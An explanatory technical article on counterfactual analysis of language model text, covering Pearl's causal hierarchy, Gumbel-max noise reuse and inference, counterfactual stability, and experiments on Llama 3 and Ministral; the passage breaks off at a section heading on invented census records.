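# Counterfactual explanations of language model behaviour and the limits of token-level interventions

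## What a counterfactual question about a language model asks

A counterfactual question about a language model asks how a particular output would have differed if one of its causes had been different. The cause may be a word in the prompt, a word the model had already written, or part of the model's internal computation. Researchers ask such questions to explain outputs, for instance to find which part of a prompt led to an insult. They also use them to test for bias, such as by checking whether an invented person's income changes when the person's sex does. The easiest change to make is to swap one word for another and generate the text again. What the swap reveals depends on how the model produces text and where chance enters the process.

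### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, or symbols. Given a prompt, a neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which form the next-token distribution. In principle, the same text always yields the same distribution, so the only randomness comes from the sampler, which draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the text. The network then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and this repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

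Engineers usually adjust the distribution before sampling a token from it. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p.

Because of random sampling, one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, note that running a system again on an unchanged prompt may produce the same difference that a researcher hoped to obtain by editing it. A single before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the edit from random variation.

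### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and linked them to seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates the levels with everyday cases.

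The lowest level, association, concerns patterns in data. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. This fact has the form $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of y given that one has observed x. The second level is intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of y if someone sets x. An example is what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. The shop can find this out with an experiment. Old sales data alone are not enough, because the price may have been high before for reasons that no longer hold.

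Counterfactuals make up the third level. They have the form $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. In Pearl's example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn had he finished. Conditioning on x′ and y′ ties the question to what actually happened to Joe. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are typically about future outcomes and counterfactual questions about events that have already occurred.

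An answer at a higher level also settles the corresponding questions at lower levels, but not the reverse. A clinical trial can show that a drug raises the recovery rate, but not whether one patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, because nobody can rerun that patient's illness without the drug.

All three levels have straightforward equivalents for a language model. For association, one can count how often "sea" follows "blue" in the model's outputs. For intervention, one can write "purple" into the text, generate many continuations and look at their distribution. For a counterfactual, one can take a single response that contained "blue" and "sea" and ask how that response would have continued with "purple" instead of "blue". Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complain that language model researchers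 often use these terms loosely, especially "counterfactual".

### Structural causal models and the three steps

Answering a question of the third kind requires a model of how the outcome came about, with mechanism separated from chance. A structural causal model does this. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines it as a set of variables V that the model explains, a set of background variables U that it leaves unexplained, and a function for each variable in V that computes its value from other variables in V and from U. The values of U therefore determine the values of V. Uncertainty enters only through a probability distribution over U, so people often call these variables noise. In the models of text generation that follow, the noise terms are independent of one another.

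Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. The first, abduction, infers the noise from what happened. The second, action, replaces the equation for the variable being changed with its imagined value. The third, prediction, recomputes the outcome in the altered model using the inferred noise.

*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses a guessing game to show why the first step matters. A player guesses the result of a fair coin toss, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. An experiment averages over tosses, so it would find that guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, and that the choice has no effect on the expected result. Yet a player who has just guessed heads and won can say with certainty that guessing tails would have lost, because the counterfactual holds that one toss fixed. The win reveals that the coin landed heads (abduction). If the player's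 guess changes to tails (action) and the coin stays as it was, the player loses (prediction).

Often the evidence only narrows down the possible values of the noise. In another of Pearl's cases, two independent fair coins decide whether a room contains oxygen and whether someone strikes a match, and a fire needs both. If an experimenter strikes a match, a fire starts with probability 1/2. Suppose instead we know only that no fire broke out. This rules out the combination of oxygen and a struck match, leaving three equally likely combinations, only one of which has oxygen. The probability that striking a match would have started a fire is therefore 1/3.

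The steps also correspond to the levels. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the procedure answers associational questions without the action step, and interventional questions with the action step but without abduction. Someone who edits a text and presses "regenerate" skips abduction, and so gets an answer to an interventional question.

### The favourite-colour example

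Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write text generation itself as a structural causal model. Let $S_{i-1}$ be the prompt together with the tokens generated so far. Each step then consists of three assignments:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

The network $f_D$ computes the next-token distribution $D_i$. The sampler $f_T$ picks the token $T_i$ from that distribution using the sampling noise $U_i$, the random numbers for this step. The third assignment appends the token to the text. The prompt and all the noise values together determine the whole output.

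Their illustration starts from the question "What is your favorite color?" and a response that names blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. The counterfactual question is how the response would have continued if it had named purple. The table gives four versions, which were constructed as examples and do not come from an experiment.

| Type of generation | Colour in the response | Noise for the continuation | Continuation |
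|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blue | original | "It is the color of the sea." |
| Interventional, text unchanged | blue | fresh | "Thanks for asking. Do you also like it?" |
| Interventional, text changed | purple | fresh | "Thanks for asking. What is your favorite?" |
| Counterfactual | purple | original | "It is the color of lavender." |

The second row changes no words, yet its continuation still differs from the original. Fresh noise alone could therefore have produced the chatty ending in the third row, so we cannot count that ending as an effect of "purple". Interventional generation, which makes the change and samples afresh, can show how continuations of "purple" and "blue" differ over many runs, but not what this response would have been. The last row reuses the original noise, and the sentence keeps its structure but mentions lavender instead of the sea. Text generated this way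 is a token-level counterfactual.

Simply fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, puts the noise in the wrong places. If each word counts as one token, "It" was the sixth token of the response in the original run, so the sampler used the sixth batch of random numbers there. If a researcher feeds in the response up to "purple" and restarts the generator from the same seed, the sampler uses the first batch for the next token, which was originally used to draw "My". Every later token is also off by five places. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by storing the generator's state at each step, so that every position gets its own noise back.

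Abduction is much easier for a language model than for a patient, because whoever runs the model can record the noise and look it up later. When nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer plausible values from the text itself, much as we inferred something about the oxygen from the absence of a fire.

Even with the noise in the right place, the answer depends on how the sampler uses it. Suppose that after "blue" the candidates for the last word are "sea" with probability 0.5, "dusk" with 0.3 and "lavender" with 0.2, and that after "purple" the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A simple sampler lays the candidates end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the one a random number lands on. If the number is 0.3 and the order is sea, dusk, lavender, the original word is "sea" and the counterfactual word is "dusk". If the order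 is sea, lavender, dusk, the original word is still "sea", but the counterfactual word is "lavender". Each word has the same probability under both samplers, so no experiment on their outputs could tell them apart.

Ravfogel and colleagues note that two structural models can agree on every interventional distribution and still define different counterfactuals. A token-level counterfactual therefore always depends on a sampling mechanism that somebody has to specify. Both research groups chose Gumbel-max sampling, which adds random noise to each logit and takes the token with the largest sum. This choice is a modelling assumption that a model's published probabilities cannot confirm.

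### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Research on explaining AI decisions uses the same word for something else. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost explained why a program had put a document in a certain class, such as hate speech, by finding a minimal set of words whose removal would change the class. For a web page classified as adult content, the set included "erotic", as one would expect, but also "welcome" and "enter".

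*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) extended the idea to automated decisions about people. An ideal explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the result. A standard example is telling a rejected loan applicant that they would have received the loan if the amount had been 16,000 dollars lower.

This kind of counterfactual explanation starts with a desired outcome and searches for a change that would produce it, whereas Pearl starts with a change and works out the outcome. Wachter and colleagues change some input variables and hold all the others fixed, while Pearl holds the noise fixed and recomputes everything that depends on the changed variable.

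This can matter a lot when advising people. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) objects that a person's features usually depend on one another, so changing one changes others. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to raise her income will also have spent less time with her employer, and her new application may fail for that reason. Wachter and colleagues had partly foreseen this problem and suggested calculating changes in income and career together.

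Unlike a classifier, which normally gives one fixed answer per input, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Goethals and colleagues therefore adapt counterfactual explanations to language models by asking which change to a prompt alters the probability that the output has some characteristic, such as toxicity, measured with a separate classifier. This is a second-level question in Pearl's scheme, because it compares the outputs of two prompts over many runs without carrying noise from one to the other. In the colour example, a counterfactual explanation would be the smallest edit to the question that makes "blue" an unlikely answer, whereas a token-level counterfactual is the particular response about lavender.

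Neither meaning concerns a language model's ability to answer a user's counterfactual questions. Tests of that ability measure the model's skill at a task rather than explain its output.

### Where a change can go

The equations for text generation allow interventions in three places. The prompt, $S_0$, is the most accessible, because anyone who can use a model can rewrite its prompt. Goethals and colleagues mostly use single words as the units to change, though they also use whole sentences and suggest that entire documents could be units.

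A researcher can also change tokens that the model has already written. The network takes its earlier output as input for each new token, so the researcher can replace "blue" with "purple" in the middle of a response and let generation resume from there. Interventional generation requires only this. A token-level counterfactual also requires access to the sampler, or at least a way to infer its noise, and a company that offers a model only through a chat window typically provides neither.

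Lastly, one can alter the network $f_D$ itself. Ravfogel and colleagues examine changes including steering, which shifts the network's internal representations along a direction associated with a concept such as gender; knowledge editing, which rewrites a stored fact; and instruction tuning, which trains the model further to follow instructions. The counterfactual question is then how a given sentence would have read if the altered network had produced it. In their experiments on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

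Two problems arise whether we change the input text or something inside the network. A token's meaning depends on its context, so the same swap can change the meaning of different texts in different ways. An edit also changes more than its author intends, because a new word brings its own associations and an adjustment inside the network can affect unrelated outputs.

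## Generating a counterfactual by reusing the sampling noise

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both use Gumbel-max sampling to turn the original noise into tokens after an edit has changed the probabilities. The noise comes from a recording or, if there is none, is inferred from the finished text.

### The Gumbel-max rule

At each position $i$, the sampler draws a separate noise value $U_{i,t}$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$. It adds this value to the logarithm of the token's probability $D_{i,t}$ and picks the token with the largest sum:

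$$T_i = \underset{t \in V}{\arg\max}\,\{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}$$

The noise values are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. A computer produces each value by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$. About nine in ten of the results lie between −1.1 and 3. Because the noise has this distribution, each token's chance of having the largest sum equals the probability the model gave it. Logits can be used instead of log probabilities, because at any one position the two differ by the same constant for every token.

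In the earlier colour example, "sea", "dusk" and "lavender" had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after "blue", and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after "purple". Suppose the sampler drew the noise values in this table.

| Candidate | Noise | Sum after "blue" | Sum after "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 0.3 | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| dusk | −0.2 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| lavender | 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.19 |

The original word is "sea" and the counterfactual word is "lavender". Listing the candidates in a different order would not change either word, because each candidate keeps its own noise value. With the sampler that lays candidates end to end on a line, the order can affect which word is chosen.

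### Replaying recorded noise

Chatzi and colleagues install the Gumbel-max rule as the model's sampler before it writes anything. Storing all the noise would take a lot of memory: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token response uses 50 million values. Their program instead saves the state of the random number generator before each draw, which in the PyTorch software library amounts to sixteen integers. Restoring a state makes the generator produce the same noise again. The counterfactual then takes five steps:

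1. Copy the original response up to the edit.
2. Insert the replacement token.
3. For the next position, restore the state saved at that position and regenerate its noise.
4. Run the network on the edited text, add the noise to the new log probabilities, and append the token with the largest sum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end-of-text token appears or the response reaches its maximum length.

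If the edit is in the prompt, there is no earlier part of the response to copy, so the program regenerates the whole response. Generation is deterministic once the sampling states are saved, so the same edit always gives the same counterfactual, and an edit that changes nothing reproduces the original text.

The program matches noise to text by token position. If the counterfactual text uses one more token than the original to express something, every later word moves one position forward and gets the noise that the original used for the next token. The two texts still share random numbers, but corresponding words after the extra token no longer get the same ones.

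The counterfactual may also be longer than the original. Suppose the original response ended at position 40 and the counterfactual continues to position 60. The structural model has noise terms for all positions up to the maximum length, but the noise at positions 41 to 60 did not affect the original text. The original therefore does not constrain those noise values, and they can be newly sampled.

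This method works on a logged response only if the program that sampled the response also saved the random number generator's states.

### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Many combinations of noise values could have produced a given text. The algorithm that Ravfogel and colleagues call hindsight Gumbel sampling therefore draws one combination at random from those that fit. At each position of the original text it does the following:

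1. Run the original network on the preceding text to get a logit $\ell(t)$ for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Draw a value for the sum belonging to the token that actually appears in the text. Since this token was chosen, its sum must have been the largest. The largest sum follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_t \exp \ell(t)$, whichever token it belongs to.
3. For every other token, draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit and cut off at the value from step 2, so that no other token can exceed the one in the text.
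4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. What is left is the noise.

The altered network, or the original network with an altered text, then generates with this noise by the usual rule.

This approach comes from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), where they used it to estimate what would have happened to simulated sepsis patients under a different treatment policy. They also mention that the noise can be inferred more crudely, by drawing sets of ordinary Gumbel values until one selects the observed outcome. For a token with probability 0.01, this takes a hundred attempts on average, and a text has many such tokens. The cut-off in step 3 produces a valid set on the first attempt.

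An example with three tokens shows what the inference does and does not determine. Suppose tokens A, B and C have original probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and probabilities $q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$ after some edit, and the text contains B. The table shows two possible draws of the noise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw: sums under $p$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.50 |
| First draw: sums under $q$ | −0.82 | 0.69 | −0.81 |
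| Second draw: sums under $p$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second draw: sums under $q$ | −0.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Both draws produce B in the original text. With the first, B would also have appeared after the edit. With the second, C was close behind and would have replaced B. A single run of the algorithm therefore gives one possible counterfactual, and repeated runs show how much the counterfactual can vary given the original text. If the noise was recorded, there is only one counterfactual, because the recording shows which case occurred.

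Ravfogel and colleagues draw fresh noise from the standard Gumbel distribution for positions past the end of the original text. If the original ended because the model produced an end-of-text token, that token is also evidence about the noise, so the inference should treat it as the last token of the text.

Hindsight inference requires the original model's logits for the entire vocabulary at every position, which in practice means having the model's weights, but it doesn't require access to the original run. If a service reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the others are left undetermined in step 3. The settings must also match those of the original run, so if the program used a temperature or top-k sampling, the inference has to start from the adjusted logits. Ravfogel and colleagues handle top-k sampling by giving every excluded token a large negative logit.

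### The probability that a token stays the same

How often B survives the edit has an exact answer. Let $p$ and $q$ be any two next-token distributions, and let the sampler use the same noise with both. The calculation is easier with $E_k = e^{-U_k}$ in place of the noise value $U_k$. If $U_k$ is standard Gumbel, then $E_k$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which means that it exceeds a positive number $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. Because

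$$\log p_k + U_k = -\log\frac{E_k}{p_k},$$

the token with the largest sum is the one with the smallest ratio $E_k/p_k$.

Token $i$ comes out under both distributions if, for every other token $k$, $E_i/p_i$ is smaller than $E_k/p_k$ and $E_i/q_i$ is smaller than $E_k/q_k$. Together these conditions require

$$E_k > m_k E_i, \qquad \text{where } m_k = \max\left(\frac{p_k}{p_i}, \frac{q_k}{q_i}\right).$$

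Suppose for the moment that $E_i$ has the value $x$. Each other token then meets its condition with probability $e^{-m_k x}$, independently of the rest. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(i \text{ both times}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-x} \prod_{k \neq i} e^{-m_k x}\,dx = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq i} m_k} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \max\left(\frac{p_k}{p_i}, \frac{q_k}{q_i}\right)}.$$

The last sum runs over all tokens, including $i$, whose own term is 1.

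This is the probability of drawing $i$ twice before anything is known about the text. To condition on having observed $i$ in the original, we divide by $p_i$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{p_i \sum_k \max\left(\frac{p_k}{p_i}, \frac{q_k}{q_i}\right)} = \frac{q_i}{\sum_k \max(q_i p_k,\; p_i q_k)}.$$

For B in the example, the three maxima are 5/3, 1 and 1. Their sum is 11/3, so the sampler draws B both times with probability 3/11, or about 0.27. Dividing this by B's original probability of 0.3 gives a retention probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. With fresh noise, the probability of drawing B after the edit would be 0.4.

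Under Gumbel-max sampling, observing a token never lowers its probability in the counterfactual. In symbols, $R_i \geq q_i$, and the proof consists of showing that the denominator in the second form of $R_i$ is at most 1. The term for $k = i$ equals $p_i q_i$. In every other term, the larger of two non-negative numbers is no greater than their sum. Therefore

$$\sum_k \max(q_i p_k,\; p_i q_k) \;\leq\; p_i q_i + q_i(1 - p_i) + p_i(1 - q_i) \;=\; 1 - (1 - p_i)(1 - q_i) \;\leq\; 1.$$

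If both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the denominator is below 1 and the observation strictly raises the token's probability.

The noise is independent across positions, so the probability that the whole continuation after the edit stays the same is the product of the retention probabilities along the original text. Even if each token had a retention probability of 0.98, a 50-token continuation would stay the same only about 36% of the time. Once one token differs, the later distributions depend on a different text and can move further apart.

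### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel-max because it satisfies a condition they named counterfactual stability. Suppose the original draw was $i$. The condition says that the counterfactual draw cannot be a different outcome $j$ if

$$\frac{q_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

In other words, $j$ can replace $i$ only if the change multiplied the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$.

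Gumbel-max meets this condition because, with the noise held fixed, going from $p$ to $q$ changes the sum for each token by $\log(q_k/p_k)$. Token $i$ had the largest sum under $p$, so another token can overtake it only if this change is larger for that token than for $i$. In the three-token example, the sum for A falls by 0.92, while the sums for B and C rise by 0.29 and 0.69. A text that contained B can therefore switch to C, provided C was less than 0.41 behind, but never to A.

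Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the condition with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The sampler draws A, and an intervention then changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. Because A has become more likely and B less likely, the counterfactual token must again be A. If the sampler had drawn B, the formula would keep B with probability 0.75 and replace it with A with probability 0.25.

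With only two tokens, every mechanism that obeys stability gives the same numbers. When A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, every sample that was A stays A. The extra 0.1 must come from samples that were B, so a quarter of B's 0.4 switches to A. Oberst and Sontag prove that for two outcomes their stability condition implies monotonicity, an assumption epidemiologists already used to calculate quantities such as the chance that a patient who recovered did so because of the treatment. They wanted a similar assumption for more than two outcomes.

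Chatzi and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds in general with top-k or top-p sampling. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the sampler chooses only from the top two. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.315 and 0.325. A and B have each lost a tenth of their probability, so by the condition above a text that contained B cannot switch to A. But B is now third and can no longer be chosen, and A may well replace it. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the cut as part of the network's computation, so they apply the condition to the probabilities after the cut, while Chatzi and colleagues apply it to the probabilities before. After the cut, B's probability is zero, so the condition allows a switch to A.

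### Why the probabilities do not settle the answer

Inverse-CDF sampling lays the candidate tokens end to end on a line. In the colour example, reordering them changed the counterfactual word without changing any probability. The three-token example shows how much the answers can differ and where Gumbel-max falls among them.

In the order A, B, C, the original probabilities assign A the interval from 0 to 0.5, B the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, and C the rest. We observed B, so the random number lay between 0.5 and 0.8. After the edit, B's interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and C's covers everything above it. Of the numbers between 0.5 and 0.8, only those below 0.6 still give B, so B stays with probability 1/3.

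When the order is B, A, C, the interval for B runs from 0 to 0.3 before the edit and from 0 to 0.4 after it, so every number that originally gave B still gives B.

| Mechanism | Counterfactual is A | Counterfactual is B | Counterfactual is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

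All four mechanisms draw A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the edit, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after it. One can also construct a mechanism with the same probabilities that never keeps an observed B in the counterfactual. In the order A, B, C, observing B lowers its counterfactual probability to 0.33, compared with 0.40 under fresh noise. The proof above shows that this cannot happen with Gumbel-max.

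Oberst and Sontag use a four-outcome example to show that inverse-CDF sampling can produce odd counterfactuals. The original probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, the new ones are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the observed outcome is number 2. With the outcomes in numerical order, the counterfactual is certain to be outcome 3, even though the probability of outcome 2 has not changed and that of outcome 3 has fallen. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places, the counterfactual is outcome 4 instead. Counterfactual stability rules out outcome 3, and Gumbel-max keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and otherwise moves to outcome 4.

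Stability also narrows the possibilities in the three-token example, but not by much. The edit multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.4, 1.33 and 2, so the only permitted switches are from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. C has to gain 0.2 in total. If all of that comes from texts that contained A, B always stays. If it all comes from texts that contained B, only 0.1 of B's 0.3 remains, so B stays with probability 1/3. Any value from 1/3 to 1 therefore fits both the token probabilities and the stability condition. The two orderings in the table give the ends of this range, and Gumbel-max gives a value inside it.

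### Arguments for Gumbel noise

Since the data cannot determine which mechanism is correct, Gumbel-max needs another justification. Chatzi and colleagues emphasise similarity to the original text. Stability favours the original token, so the counterfactual should differ only where the edit justifies a change. In their test on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, Gumbel-max stayed closer to the original text than inverse-CDF sampling, and both stayed closer than sampling with fresh noise.

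However, other mechanisms can keep the original token more often than Gumbel-max does. Averaged over all three possible original tokens in the example, Gumbel-max keeps the original 67% of the time, while inverse-CDF sampling in the order B, A, C keeps it 70% of the time, the highest rate the probabilities allow. Someone who cared only about staying close to the original would choose a mechanism that maximises this rate.

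Ravfogel and colleagues appeal instead to a classic theory of choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a decision by adding a random disturbance to each option's fixed value and having the person choose the option with the largest total. Thurstone used normally distributed disturbances. Using a 1977 theorem by John Yellott, Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler works this way with independent, identically distributed noise, and its choices among more than two tokens must follow the softmax probabilities of its logits, then the noise must be Gumbel, which makes the sampler Gumbel-max.

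The argument depends on accepting that family, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice "an appeal to precedent". Thurstone was describing how people compare things, which is not evidence about how a program draws tokens. The theorem also fixes the distribution of the noise only for a single draw, at one position in one context. A counterfactual involves two contexts, so it requires a separate assumption that the same noise values carry over from one to the other. A sampler could use one set of Gumbel values for the text with "blue" and an unrelated set for the text with "purple". It would satisfy Thurstone's model in both cases, but its counterfactuals would be no different from fresh samples.

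The remaining reason to use the method is convenience. Gumbel-max works for any next-token distribution, does not depend on how the vocabulary is numbered, and has a simple procedure for inferring the noise.

### Objections and other mechanisms

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application and must be justified by domain knowledge. Their example is a patient whose outcome can be bad, better or best. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. The patient was not treated and the outcome was "better". If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, the counterfactual outcome under treatment should be "better" or "best". But treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged,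 so stability permits a switch to "bad". Gumbel-max gives that switch a probability of about 0.06.

In this case, inverse-CDF sampling with the outcomes in their natural order works better. It gives "better" with probability 2/3, "best" with probability 1/3, and never gives "bad". The order helps because it reflects medical knowledge. Tokens in a vocabulary have no such order, so there is no comparable remedy for language models. The objection still applies to them, because a researcher may know things about a text that stability does not account for, such as that two tokens are synonyms.

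Haugh and Singal also object to choosing a single mechanism. They give each context its own noise variable and treat the dependence between these variables as unknown. They then search over every possible dependence to find the lowest and highest answers to the counterfactual question. They apply this method to the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to cover her scans, in which a court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid for them. Researchers who believe in stability can add it as a constraint, which narrows the range, but Haugh and Singal caution that the narrower range may exclude the true answer if the real mechanism does not satisfy the constraint. They also used the method to show that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism with the stability property, a question that Oberst and Sontag had left open.

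Such bounds are easy to calculate for a single token but quickly become unmanageable across a whole response, because each possible counterfactual token leads to a different context with its own distribution. In the breast cancer model, which has seven health states and seven possible observations, the calculation took about two hours for ten time periods. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and may generate hundreds in a row.

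Another complaint is that Gumbel-max shifts probability between outcomes that did not occur. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a system that could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2 and moved to state 1. According to the paper, this observation carries no information about whether state 0 or state 2 would have been likelier under different circumstances, so the counterfactual should not adjust their probabilities. Suppose the original probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the altered ones are 0.2, 0 and 0.8. Given that state 1 occurred, the counterfactual probability of state 2 under Gumbel-max is 0.89 instead of 0.8, and that of state 0 is 0.11 instead of 0.2.

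The shift follows from holding the noise fixed. Both unobserved states must have had smaller sums than state 1, and the one whose probability rises by the larger factor makes up more of the gap. Stability does not require the shift, since a mechanism can satisfy stability for these probabilities and keep the odds at 0.2 to 0.8, though a defender could reply that the shift is exactly what carrying over the noise means. In a language model, when an edit makes the original token impossible, the effect would favour the tokens whose probability the edit raises by the largest factor. A single counterfactual text could then make the edit appear to have a larger effect than ordinary samples from the edited prompt would.

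*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing between mechanisms by a measurable criterion. It defines a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max as a special case and selects the member that performs best, for example the one with the lowest variance when estimating a treatment effect. The estimate averages differences between an original and a counterfactual outcome, so if shared noise makes the two outcomes rise and fall together, most of the random variation cancels out and fewer samples are needed. This is a good reason to prefer a mechanism as a statistical tool, but it gives no reason to believe that the resulting counterfactual is what would have happened to a particular patient or text.

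### A fact about the program or a convention

A language model's sampler is software, so its developers can look up how it turns random numbers into tokens, whereas nobody can fully inspect the biological mechanism behind a patient's outcome. When Chatzi and colleagues generate a response with Gumbel-max and replay the noise on an edited text, the counterfactual is a fact about what their program would have produced from that text with the same random numbers.

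Ravfogel and colleagues apply the method more widely. They sampled text from the models' full distributions, then inferred the noise as if Gumbel-max had produced the text. When a text comes from an unknown sampler, assuming Gumbel-max is a convention, and the resulting counterfactual is one of many that fit the model's probabilities.

Using the deployed sampler's real mechanism does not always give a more useful answer. If a program uses inverse-CDF sampling, its literal counterfactuals depend on how the vocabulary is numbered. Renumbering the tokens would change what the program "would have written" without changing any probability or anything the network has learned. The numbering is therefore irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know what the network associates with "purple".

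Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual outcomes over all the original outcomes a system produces gives the ordinary interventional average, which is the same for every valid mechanism. In the three-token example, the overall share of B rises from 0.3 to 0.4 with either sampler. The choice of mechanism also doesn't affect the average difference in income between invented men and women, provided the original people are a fair sample of what the model generates. It can change claims about a particular text, such as that this response would have mentioned lavender or that this invented person would have earned less. It can also change counts of how many individual texts would have changed, since mechanisms with identical averages can distribute the changes differently. For such claims, a researcher can at least repeat the analysis with a second mechanism, as Chatzi and colleagues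 did with inverse-CDF sampling when they measured similarity to the original text.

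## What reused noise has shown about bias, model edits and model comparison

Researchers have reused the same noise across texts to find out what one word contributes to a story, how an invented person's sex affects their income, whether editing a model has side effects, and which of several models performs best. These experiments all used small open models, most of them released in 2024.

### Changing one word in a story

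Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, for a short fantasy story about a captain, with a happy or sad ending. In the model's story, Captain Lyra searches for the Golden Isle, which grants one wish to whoever finds it. She finds a chest of gold, but the island fades when she touches it, and she realises she has given up her crew and family for nothing.

They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the text diverged from the original within a few words and became a story about a goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, the second sentence was identical to the original. This version diverged only in the third sentence, where the original next mentioned Lyra by name. "Lyra" was now unlikely there, so the sampler picked "she" instead. In the rest of this version, Maeve wished for her lost love,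 who returned out of the mist.

This one ending doesn't show that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings. When Chatzi and colleagues kept Lyra's name and changed "sea" to "blue", the story also ended with the captain reuniting with a lost love. With this particular noise, it seems that several small changes could produce the happy ending. Learning about the effect of the name itself would require repeating the edit on many stories and counting the endings.

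Deleting the word "trusty" from the first sentence changed only the last few words of the story. The noise is tied to positions, and the deletion moves every later word, but the definition that Chatzi and colleagues use keeps the noise aligned by letting the edited opening have any length and giving the next token the noise that originally followed the opening. This only protects against shifts caused by the edit itself. If the regenerated text later gains or loses a token, the noise is misaligned from then on and is no better than fresh noise at keeping the two texts alike.

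### Replacing words in chat responses

Chatzi and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Mistral. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated a short answer to each. They made two edited versions of each answer, replacing a random token in the first half for one and in the second half for the other. Each replacement was a token with a reasonable probability at that point. They then regenerated everything after the replacement, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise.

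The comparison used normalised edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, relative to their length. Averaged over the 4,000 edits, reusing the noise kept the texts closer to the original with both models, even under top-k and top-p sampling, where counterfactual stability can fail. Llama's regenerated texts stayed closer to the original than Ministral's, whether or not the noise was reused.

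The mathematics of Gumbel-max gives reason to expect this advantage for a single token. The experiment shows that it also holds for whole responses, even when tokens shift position. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the meaning of the replaced word, because the average includes replacements that would have been near-synonyms and others that would have reversed a statement.

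### Sex, race and income in invented census records

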